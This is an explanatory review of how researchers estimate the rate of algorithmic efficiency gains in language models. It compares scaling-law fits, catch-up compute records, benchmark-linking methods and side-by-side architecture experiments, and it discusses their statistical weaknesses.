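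The final version labels its confidence intervals inconsistently. The main text gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix call it a 90% interval. A footnote gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months without a label, which appears to be the 95% interval. The Epoch AI newsletter also labels its range of 1.5x to 64x a year as 95%, but those factors correspond to halving times of about 21 and 2 months, so 90% is probably the right label there too.

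The estimate looks less precise mostly because of the switch to pooled estimates, since the pooled interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months in the first version. The pooled interval is the better one to use because nobody knows which formula is correct. Its fast end, 1.7 months, would mean more than 130x a year, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of it. The slow end is about 1.4x a year.

The medians also changed. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which helped lower the preferred formula's halving time from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The change is well within the stated uncertainty, but it raises the yearly factor from 2.7x to 3.9x.

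Several other checks on the final data gave similar results. Adding the irreducible loss E, which the preferred formula sets to zero, gave a median of 5.4 months. Allowing for different vocabularies gave 5.5 months, and allowing for the similarity of models from the same paper gave 4.5 months.

The definition of training data mattered more. Ho and colleagues normally count each token once, however often the model sees it. When they counted every repetition, the median fell to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22. When they also assumed a single pass for models whose number of passes they did not know, the interval included negative values, so the fit no longer showed that efficiency had improved. They give little weight to these variants because each repetition of a text improves a model less than the one before, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes.

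They also checked the result without a scaling law, by comparing the compute of successive models with about the same perplexity. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months at the perplexity of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, and every 16.6 months at that of ALiBi, a later model. These rates, equivalent to efficiency gains of 2.0x and 1.7x a year, are slower than the main estimate but within its interval. Each is based on only a handful of models.

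The data cannot show whether progress sped up. Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated the test for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the chosen year in every test, but the difference was large only for 2017. They say their method has too little statistical power to detect smaller changes.

### How much came from compute, the transformer and Chinchilla

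Ho and colleagues credit 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more training data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. They used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from one model to another, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for images. In the final version of their paper, 50% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 comes from more parameters, 26% from more data and 24% from more efficient use of data. Algorithms get 44% of the credit for the improvement from the 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 5% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share shrank mainly because developers began to increase compute faster, not because algorithmic progress slowed.

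Algorithms can improve quickly and still account for a small share of the progress in language models. Training compute doubled about every six months over this period, or 4x a year, so it outpaced even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Compounding that gain from 2014 to 2023 gives a total of 22,000x. Ho and colleagues call this figure a naive extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues later re-examined it by experiment.

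To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The fitted reduction was 5.4%. They calculated how much more compute another architecture would need to achieve the same reduction. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate was 9.6x, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 34.5x. On a logarithmic scale, 9.6x is 23% of the total gain over nine years, or about two years of progress. The paper's first version gave 7.2x and "nearly two years".

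The transformer estimate has several weaknesses. Transformers appear only in the later part of the data, when models were also larger, and three of the alternative formulas gave a notably bigger effect for them. Ho and colleagues did not adjust for the length of text a model can take into account, which may favour transformers. They also estimated progress with transformers excluded, but this removed about half the data, and the 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months was too wide to be useful.

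In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the Chinchilla model and a scaling law that changed how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Developers had previously followed a law from Kaplan and colleagues, training very large models on comparatively little text. GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. For a range of compute budgets, Ho and colleagues calculated the lowest loss possible when dividing compute by Kaplan's law, then the compute needed to match that loss using Hoffmann's.

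In the first version, Ho and colleagues found a saving of roughly 2x to 4x for large models, depending on scale. At one halving every eight months, that equals 8 to 16 months of progress, the figure in their summary on Epoch AI's website. The final version lowers the saving to 1.25x for models the size of GPT-2 and 1.6x for models the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. At the final halving time of 7.5 months, these savings equal only about two to five months of progress, so the website's figure is out of date.

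### Compute and algorithms rose together

The hardest problem for this method is that developers adopted better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time. To separate their effects, an analyst needs to know how well old methods would have worked at the new scale, and few developers tested this. As Anson Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter, published results don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had made GPT-4 ten times larger with the techniques of its day. Analysts have to estimate such results from the formula.

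An invented example shows how much rides on it. Suppose that the loss of new models falls by 10% a year while their training compute grows 4x a year, and that loss falls as a power of compute. The implied rate of algorithmic progress depends on the exponent:

| Exponent on compute | Yearly fall in loss from compute alone | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 9.2% | 1.1x a year |
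| 0.05 | 6.7% | 2.1x a year |
| 0.03 | 4.1% | 8.4x a year |

Extra compute explains nearly all of the improvement if the exponent is high but less than half if it is low, in which case matching each remaining percentage point would take a great deal of compute. All three rows fit the same history equally well, so finding the right exponent requires comparing models of different sizes from the same date.

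Ho and colleagues' fit implies an exponent of about 0.05, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.048 but far below the values of about 0.3 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of their data explains the difference from Hoffmann and colleagues' values. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and the two earlier laws have similar slopes over most of that range.

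Leaving out the irreducible loss could also lower the exponent, because the total loss falls more slowly than the part that training can remove. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because adding the term barely changed their exponents. But they estimated the term at roughly zero for WikiText-103, so their test is weak evidence about how a realistic value would affect the exponents.

The split of progress between parameters and data is similarly ambiguous, because models and datasets grew together and using either more efficiently lowers the loss. In the preferred fit, nearly all the progress comes from more efficient use of data, and the trend for parameters is indistinguishable from zero. Across random resamplings, higher estimates of one trend tended to come with lower estimates of the other. Anson Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result and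 attribute most of the gain to parameters, although the overall rate was much more stable. The split therefore provides no evidence about whether better data or better methods drove progress.

### If developers' algorithms are not equally good

The formula's only measure of algorithmic quality is the date, so it assumes that all developers have equally good methods and data at any given time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT argues that this assumption can bias the estimated rate in either direction. Whitfill gives the example that, under this assumption, Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025, and xAI could not have had better ones than university researchers.

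Unequal quality would only add noise if it were unrelated to scale. But developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. There are two plausible patterns:

- **Developers with better algorithms use more data.** Large models then do well partly because of their algorithms, but the fit credits scale with all of it. The exponent comes out too high and algorithmic progress too low.
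- **Developers with better algorithms use less data.** A company that already leads its rivals may see no need for a larger run. Small models then do surprisingly well, so scale seems to matter less than it does, and algorithmic progress comes out too high.

Whitfill simulated the bias using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, and set the true rate of improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. The standard method estimated a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between algorithmic quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much quality differs among developers, which Whitfill had to assume, so the simulation shows that the bias could be large, but not how large it is.

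As a rough measure, Whitfill compared the β of around 0.37 from experiments that hold algorithms fixed with the β of around 0.04 from Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate is the yearly decline divided by β, so a β that is nine times too low would make the rate nine times too high. Because this factor applies to the growth rate rather than the yearly multiple, correcting for it would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x a year, or a halving time of around six years.

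Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons not to take the ninefold figure literally. The formula behind the experimental exponent includes the irreducible loss and Ho and colleagues' formula does not, so the two exponents don't measure quite the same thing. The calculation also corrects only β, although by Whitfill's derivation the same bias would also inflate the yearly decline, making the overstatement even larger. Whitfill does not claim to know which pattern is more common, and the comparison of exponents is only weak evidence for the second pattern.

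The note addresses the 2024 paper. It came out in August 2025, four months before *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho also worked on. But Whitfill says the general problem affects almost all estimates based on published models, and recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho concedes that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and calls the criticism potentially devastating.

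Whitfill also found a bug in the code for the 2024 paper, separate from the statistical argument. According to Ho, the bug did not change the numbers much.

### A second estimate, from the length of tasks

A later estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoids part of this problem by replacing perplexity with the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

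They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which gives:

growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, and s is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in compute. Rearranging the equation gives the rate of progress:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = growth in time horizon ÷ s − growth in training compute

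This is the same calculation as in the invented example, with task length in place of loss, and it depends just as heavily on the slope. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the slope by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, rather than across developers. Each family contains models of several sizes with nearly the same algorithms and data, so the slope cannot reflect larger models having better methods. The team measured time horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the rest from benchmark scores.

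The Llama models were all trained on the same text regardless of size, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. A single slope of about 0.45 then fitted the 30 data points well, which means that ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon by a factor of about 2.8.

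They took the other two growth rates from the non-Chinese models in METR's data for which compute estimates exist. The result was growth of about 3.5x a year (a logarithmic rate of 1.265), with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x (0.667 to 3.614). This is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate despite using a different measure of performance, but the intervals are so wide that such close agreement is partly luck. The estimate also includes gains from post-training, which perplexity on standard texts largely misses.

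Whitfill and colleagues warn against generalizing from a slope based on only two families. The relationship also levelled off somewhat for the largest models, which suggests that the slope changes with scale. Estimates of algorithmic progress are sensitive to this slope. If the time horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows 4x a year (both rounded), a slope of 0.45 implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year. A slope of 0.35 would imply more than 7x, and a slope of 0.6 only 1.8x.

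## Tracking the least compute needed for each capability level since 2023

Another way to estimate the rate is to pick a capability level and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Unlike Ho and colleagues' fit, this method doesn't depend on a formula relating loss to model size and data. For models from 2023 to 2025, it gives typical rates of 10x to 60x a year, compared with their figure of about 3x, but the result varies greatly with the level chosen.

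An analyst chooses a score, lists the models that reached it in order of release, and keeps the first model and each later one that used less training compute than all those before it. The analyst then plots the compute these models used on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the rate. If it falls by 1.2 powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, each year.

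Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, applied this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only estimates labeled "confident" or "likely", and took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

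### One level and one pair of models

In Scher's data, 39 models scored 25 or more on the index. The first was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, on 23 July 2024. Seven of them set a record for low compute, the last on 15 July 2025, when the Korean company LG released a model with 1.2 billion parameters. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) reports that this model was trained on 12 trillion tokens using 8.65 × 10²² FLOP, which agrees with the 6ND approximation. The line through the seven records falls by a factor of 210 (2.32 powers of ten) a year, so the compute needed halved about every seven weeks.

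One unusual model can move such a line a long way. When Scher recalculated the records leaving out each of the seven models in turn, the rate at this level ranged from 50x to about 320x. The records at levels 15, 20 and 25 all end on the same date, so the small LG model apparently pulls down all three lines.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out 7.5 months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. That is an 11-fold reduction in compute, or 46-fold a year if that pace continued. Scher chose the pair because both were close to the most efficient models of their time, so the comparison illustrates the trend but adds little independent evidence for it.

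### From many levels to one rate

Scher repeated the calculation at every fifth point of the index:

| Score reached | Record-setters | First and last record | Yearly factor | Yearly factor with any one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16x | 9x to 22x |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70x | 1.2x to 10 million x |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11x | 8x to 13x |
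| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6x | 8x to 33x |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210x | 50x to 320x |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17x | 14x to 26x |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26x | 21x to 9,500x |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16x | 9x to 17,000x |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000x | 3,300x to 210,000x |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1x | too few models |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11x | too few models |
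| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7x | too few models |

The median of these slopes is 16x a year, which means the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement and giving less to the lowest levels and none to levels of 50 and above. The result was 57x a year, rounded to 60x in the title.

The median is the safer of the two figures because a single capability level strongly affects the weighted average. Without the level at 45, which carries only 8 of the 68 points of weight, the weighted average would be about 25x. The results also depend on which compute estimates are included. Using only the "confident" estimates lowers the median to 13x and the weighted average to 47x. Using every available estimate, however uncertain, raises the median to 70x but barely changes the weighted average,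 at 55x.

Scher's overall guess, which also draws on earlier research, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast that the least compute needed to score 65 would fall to about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by 29 September 2026. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who criticized the method, expected 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall. Testing these forecasts requires the index to stay the same, but Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

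### How a few models produce absurd rates

The 30,000x figure comes from six models released over seven months. The first model recorded at that level was xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, by the available estimates. As Scher points out, this drop reflects xAI using far more compute than the level required, not a tenfold algorithmic improvement in one week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate above 3,000x, because the remaining models also span only a few months.

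*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a more extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

Errors distort the yearly factor more over short periods. If an analyst compares two models and underestimates the compute of the later one by half, the yearly factor comes out 1.4 times too high when the models are two years apart, but 2⁶, or 64, times too high when they are two months apart. The low figures at levels 50 and 60 are no more reliable than the high one at 45, since each comes from two models less than two months apart.

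### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

These are rates of catch-up progress, which analysts can observe by comparing an early model with a later one that reached the same capability using less compute. Frontier progress is much harder to measure because developers rarely test old methods at the scale of today's largest training runs.

Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress because distillation helps it more, and because later developers know that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the first developer got there. But frontier progress could be faster if extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements at the frontier. Matching the effect of a new method with compute alone would then take a very large amount of compute, so the method would count as a correspondingly large gain.

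Shah's main objection was that the starting models were atypical. Many people believe that Meta and xAI made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so a model that catches up with Llama 3.1-405B or Grok 3 will look very efficient. Shah suggested estimating one rate for catching up with those models and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x.

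Shah then accepted that the two models did not drive the results, though he still thought the drop in the average was large for so few data points. He also agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up progress. The main disagreement is over how far above 3x the true figure is.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

No single test covers both the weak models of the past and the strong ones of today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho, Shah and three others, joins many benchmarks together. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models took both tests and so reveal which is harder. The formula is:

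score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The team fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by setting D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

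A single capability number cannot describe everything a model does. Claude models, for example, do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The number still predicts most scores well, and the fit uses neither dates nor compute, so the scale has no trend built in from either.

### From the capability scale to a yearly rate

The main estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

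C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Like Whitfill and colleagues, the team estimated the slope, k, within families of models that share a recipe and so have the same b. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

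Once k is known, any other model's capability and compute determine its b. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is the paper's central estimate.

Its range, 1x to 50x, mostly reflects uncertainty about k. The slopes for Meta's first two families, 0.18 and 0.20, imply rates of 5x and 4x. The slope for Llama 3.1 is only 0.12, so more of the improvement is credited to algorithms and the implied rate is 20x. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Scher objects that a slope from 12 models is a weaker basis for an estimate than the larger set of models used in the direct method.

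The paper also applies the direct method to bands of capability instead of minimum scores. The median estimate is 10x a year, but the estimates range from 2x to 400x depending on the band. Moving one band by 0.1 units, from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7, cuts the estimate from 300x to 10x.

| Estimate | Central yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scher, median of the levels | 16x | 2.1x to 30,000x across levels |
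| Scher, weighted average | 57x | same levels |
| Scher, overall guess | 20x | 2x to 200x (80% interval) |
| Rosetta Stone, slope from families, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Rosetta Stone, slope from families, models with the highest b | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Rosetta Stone, slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x (95% interval) |
| Rosetta Stone, slope from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.8x (95% interval) |
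| Rosetta Stone, direct method | 10x | 2x to 400x across bands |
| Rosetta Stone, regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x (95% interval) |

The narrow intervals in the rows that take the slope from all models are misleading. Fitting a line to all the models counts some of the gains from newer methods as gains from compute, which makes k too high, at 0.22, and the rate of progress too low. The regression includes release date to avoid this, but, like the 2024 fit, it has difficulty separating the effects of compute and algorithms. Its estimate of 20x implies a k of about 0.12, so most of the gap between the 3x and 20x estimates comes from the difference in k. Including distilled models has a much smaller effect, lowering the main estimate from 6x to 5x.

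Anson Ho's February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI repeats most of these figures but gives the main range as 2x to 50x. The lower end should be 1x, as in the paper, because the paper's interval for the Llama 2 family runs from 1x to 10x. The newsletter includes Scher's 16x median and overall guess but omits the 60x figure.

### GPT-3 against gpt-oss-20b

A comparison over a longer period gives a slower rate. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. It scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Ho converted the higher score into an equivalent reduction in compute, using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. This gives an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year, which compounds to roughly 40x to 4,000x over the whole period.

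The compute figure is plausible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card gives 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours for training gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. At 40% utilization, 210,000 hours for the 20b model would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Over five years, a twofold error in compute would change the yearly factor by only about 15%, much less than in Scher's shorter series. But this comparison uses only one pair of models and one exam, and it includes years before 2023, when progress may have been slower.

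### Errors in the compute figures

An early version of Scher's analysis gave around 200x a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for two models. Scher corrected the figures, but the method is unusually vulnerable to such mistakes. It selects the lowest compute figure at each capability level, so an estimate that is too low gets selected and distorts the trend line, while one that is too high is usually excluded.

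The data leave out models with no compute estimate, which also distorts the trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo is missing, although it had already scored 8.3 before the stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 is therefore the first model in the data at level 5, as well as at levels 10, 15 and 20, and the line at level 5 starts from a much larger model than it should. OpenAI's o1 is also missing. It reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, so including it would make the line at that level less steep. Shah expects the omissions to make progress look slower overall, because the companies that keep their compute secret may also have the most efficient models.

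### Optimization for benchmarks

Developers may train their models to do well on popular benchmarks without making them better at much else. Developers of newer models have had more time to do this, so it would make progress look faster than it is. Scher's index also includes tests of tool use, and hardly anyone was training models for tool use two years earlier.

The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this bias by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading company had reported results and once from benchmarks on which none had. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the paper's average k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute. A bias of that size would double the yearly factor if it had appeared within a single year, but would raise it by only about 25% if it had built up over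 three years.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found a much larger effect on MMLU. It studied training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the kind of test a model will face when training it, whether or not the test's questions leak. Newer models seemed to perform better than older ones with the same compute, but after an adjustment for this kind of training, both followed the same scaling law. This weakens the GPT-3 comparison, which relies on MMLU, more than it weakens estimates that combine dozens of benchmarks.

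### Post-training and the cost of answers

Scher's compute figures generally cover only pretraining. Scher believes post-training adds less than 10% for the vast majority of the models, with Grok 4 a known exception. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning techniques could let a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Counting only pretraining gives a tenfold saving, and counting both gives a 9.2-fold saving.

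The omission is harmless at that scale, but it becomes serious when post-training uses as much compute as pretraining. The count then leaves out half of the newer model's compute, which makes the model look twice as efficient as it is. Ho's guess of 10x a year is meant to include post-training, but it is based on judgement rather than a fitted trend.

Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older Qwen2.5-72B, and Scher estimates that the newer model's answers cost about ten times as much. Scher sets this aside because the cost of any one task is usually small. Shah thinks it matters for economically valuable work, where the price of each answer affects whether anyone would use the model.

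### Evidence from 2026 models

Later work still relies on the 2025 estimates. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, uses the Rosetta Stone figure of 6x a year for modern models. The Epoch Capabilities Index includes newer systems, and GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But a faster rise can come from more compute as well as better algorithms, so the index alone does not show how fast efficiency is improving.

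*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against very fast progress. It uses about 7,000 evaluations of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate an upper limit on scores at each amount of pretraining compute, set so that only the top 2% of models exceed it. If the compute needed for a given score were falling quickly, newer models should have scored above the limits estimated from older ones. On four of six benchmarks, the limits barely moved from one period to the next. Limits based on models up to March 2025 also held for most open models released over the following year. The clear exception was difficult mathematics, where scores kept rising, mainly among models with the most compute.

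The comparisons between periods are weak evidence against a moderate rate of progress. Most of the periods last three months, and in that time progress of 3x a year would reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 1.3. The year of later models is a stronger test, and a 16-fold gain should have shown up there. However, the study leaves out post-training compute, and a limit for the top 2% may miss the rare record-setting models that Scher's method tracks.

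Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Part of both increases may come from training small models on more text, which uses more compute. The larger rise in mathematics suggests that much of the recent gain is in mathematical reasoning. The Rosetta Stone team think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a rate based on them may be too high for other abilities.

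## Training old and new architectures side by side

Researchers who use statistical fits have to infer how an old design would perform with a modern amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained old and new designs on the same text, to see whether identifiable inventions could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' fit implies. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year, and most of that gain exists only in large training runs.

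Those figures come from a November 2026 revision. The first version, from a year earlier, gave 6,930x, or 2.23x a year, and most discussion of the paper uses those earlier numbers. Gundlach and colleagues also kept 6,930x in their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference.

The yearly rates make a fairer comparison than the totals, because Ho and colleagues' total covers nine years and the experiments cover eleven. At 2.83x a year, eleven years would give about 93,000x.

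### Removing one improvement at a time

The team started with a small modern transformer and swapped one component at a time for an older one. The components included the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, normalization and encoding of token order. They measured the compute-efficiency gain for each swap. For improvements that are hard to test in small models, they surveyed published comparisons.

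| Improvement | Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block of the network instead of after it | Experiment | 1.87x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Experiment | 1.09x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | Experiment | 1.67x |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | Experiment | under 1.05x |
| Mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a few parts of the model | Literature | up to 2x |
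| Better tokenizers, which split text into tokens | Literature | up to 1.7x |
| Better training data | Literature | about 3x |

No single change in the experiments gave as much as 4x, and the separate gains don't multiply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that in the first version, the parts separating a 2017-style transformer from a modern one should have given 3.5x together but gave only 1.3x. The combined figure depends on the method of comparison. Curves fitted to many runs gave the 1.3x, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7x in the revision.

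The oldest design in the study was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that was standard in language modelling before the transformer. At the smallest scale, the modern transformer was 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM, or 6.3x in the first version. Multiplying 6.3x by the literature estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers gives about 60x, or 1.45x a year over eleven years. The 22,000x figure is more than 350 times as large.

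### Why the gain grows with scale

Improvements that work better in larger models could supply the missing factor. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on samples of C4, a collection of web pages. They spent the same effort on tuning the learning rate for each design, then fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute:

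L − E = a × C^(−α)

They set E, the irreducible loss, at 1.9. The constant a and the exponent α differ between designs, and a higher α means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

Suppose that a transformer with compute C_T reaches the same loss as an LSTM with compute C_L. Then:

a_T × C_T^(−α_T) = a_L × C_L^(−α_L)

Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T gives the compute-efficiency gain:

gain = C_L ÷ C_T = k × C_T^(α_T/α_L − 1)

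Here k is a constant that depends on the two values of a and on α_L. If the exponents are equal, the power of C_T is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The fitted exponents are about 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which makes the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

The measured gain grew over a short range of losses, from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. This drop in loss reduces the part of the loss above 1.9 from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. The transformer needs 1.36^(1/0.093), or 27, times as much compute to achieve that reduction, while the LSTM needs 1.36^(1/0.067), or 98, times as much. The gain therefore grows by 98 ÷ 27, or 3.6x, from 7.9x to about 28x.

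The first version reported gains of 6.3x and 26x at these losses. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, places the two results at 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gain rose 4.1-fold while compute rose 30-fold, so the gain grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42.

Most other changes shifted the curve without changing its slope. The 2017-style and modern transformers had almost the same exponent, and so did transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent.

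### The extrapolation to 3,360x

To estimate the gain in real training runs, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. They split the total into three parts. The last column gives each part's share of the revised total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | First version | Revision | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan proportions | 725x | 352x | 72% |
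| From Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7x | 3.7x | 16% |
| Improvements with the same gain at every scale | 2.6x | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 6,930x | 3,360x | |
| Yearly factor | 2.23x | 2.1x | |

The two measurements in the first version are enough for a rough calculation. Extending the line from 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, with a power of 0.42, gives a gain of about 5,800x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, before allowing for mixture of experts. The team's estimate, which comes from the whole curves, is of the same order of magnitude.

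In the revision, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x depending on the assumptions behind it, equivalent to 1.75x to 2.6x a year. That range includes the statistical estimate of 22,000x, so the experiments neither contradict nor confirm it.

"Frontier" here refers to a trend line through notable models, not to the largest training runs. GPT-3 had already used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, over 20 times the frontier figure for 2023. Because the gain grows with compute, the same curves would imply a larger total gain for the largest models.

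### From Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions

The 3.7x for better proportions comes from a calculation, with no training involved. Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann and colleagues' law as the truth and asked how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice instead. Under that advice, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the two should grow at similar rates. The formula in the paper gives these savings:

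| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving from Chinchilla proportions |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7x |
| 2 × 10²³ | 9x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x |

The saving almost disappears around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where both rules give nearly the same proportions, and grows steeply above that. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is partly why the error lasted until 2022. The error wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of expensive runs.

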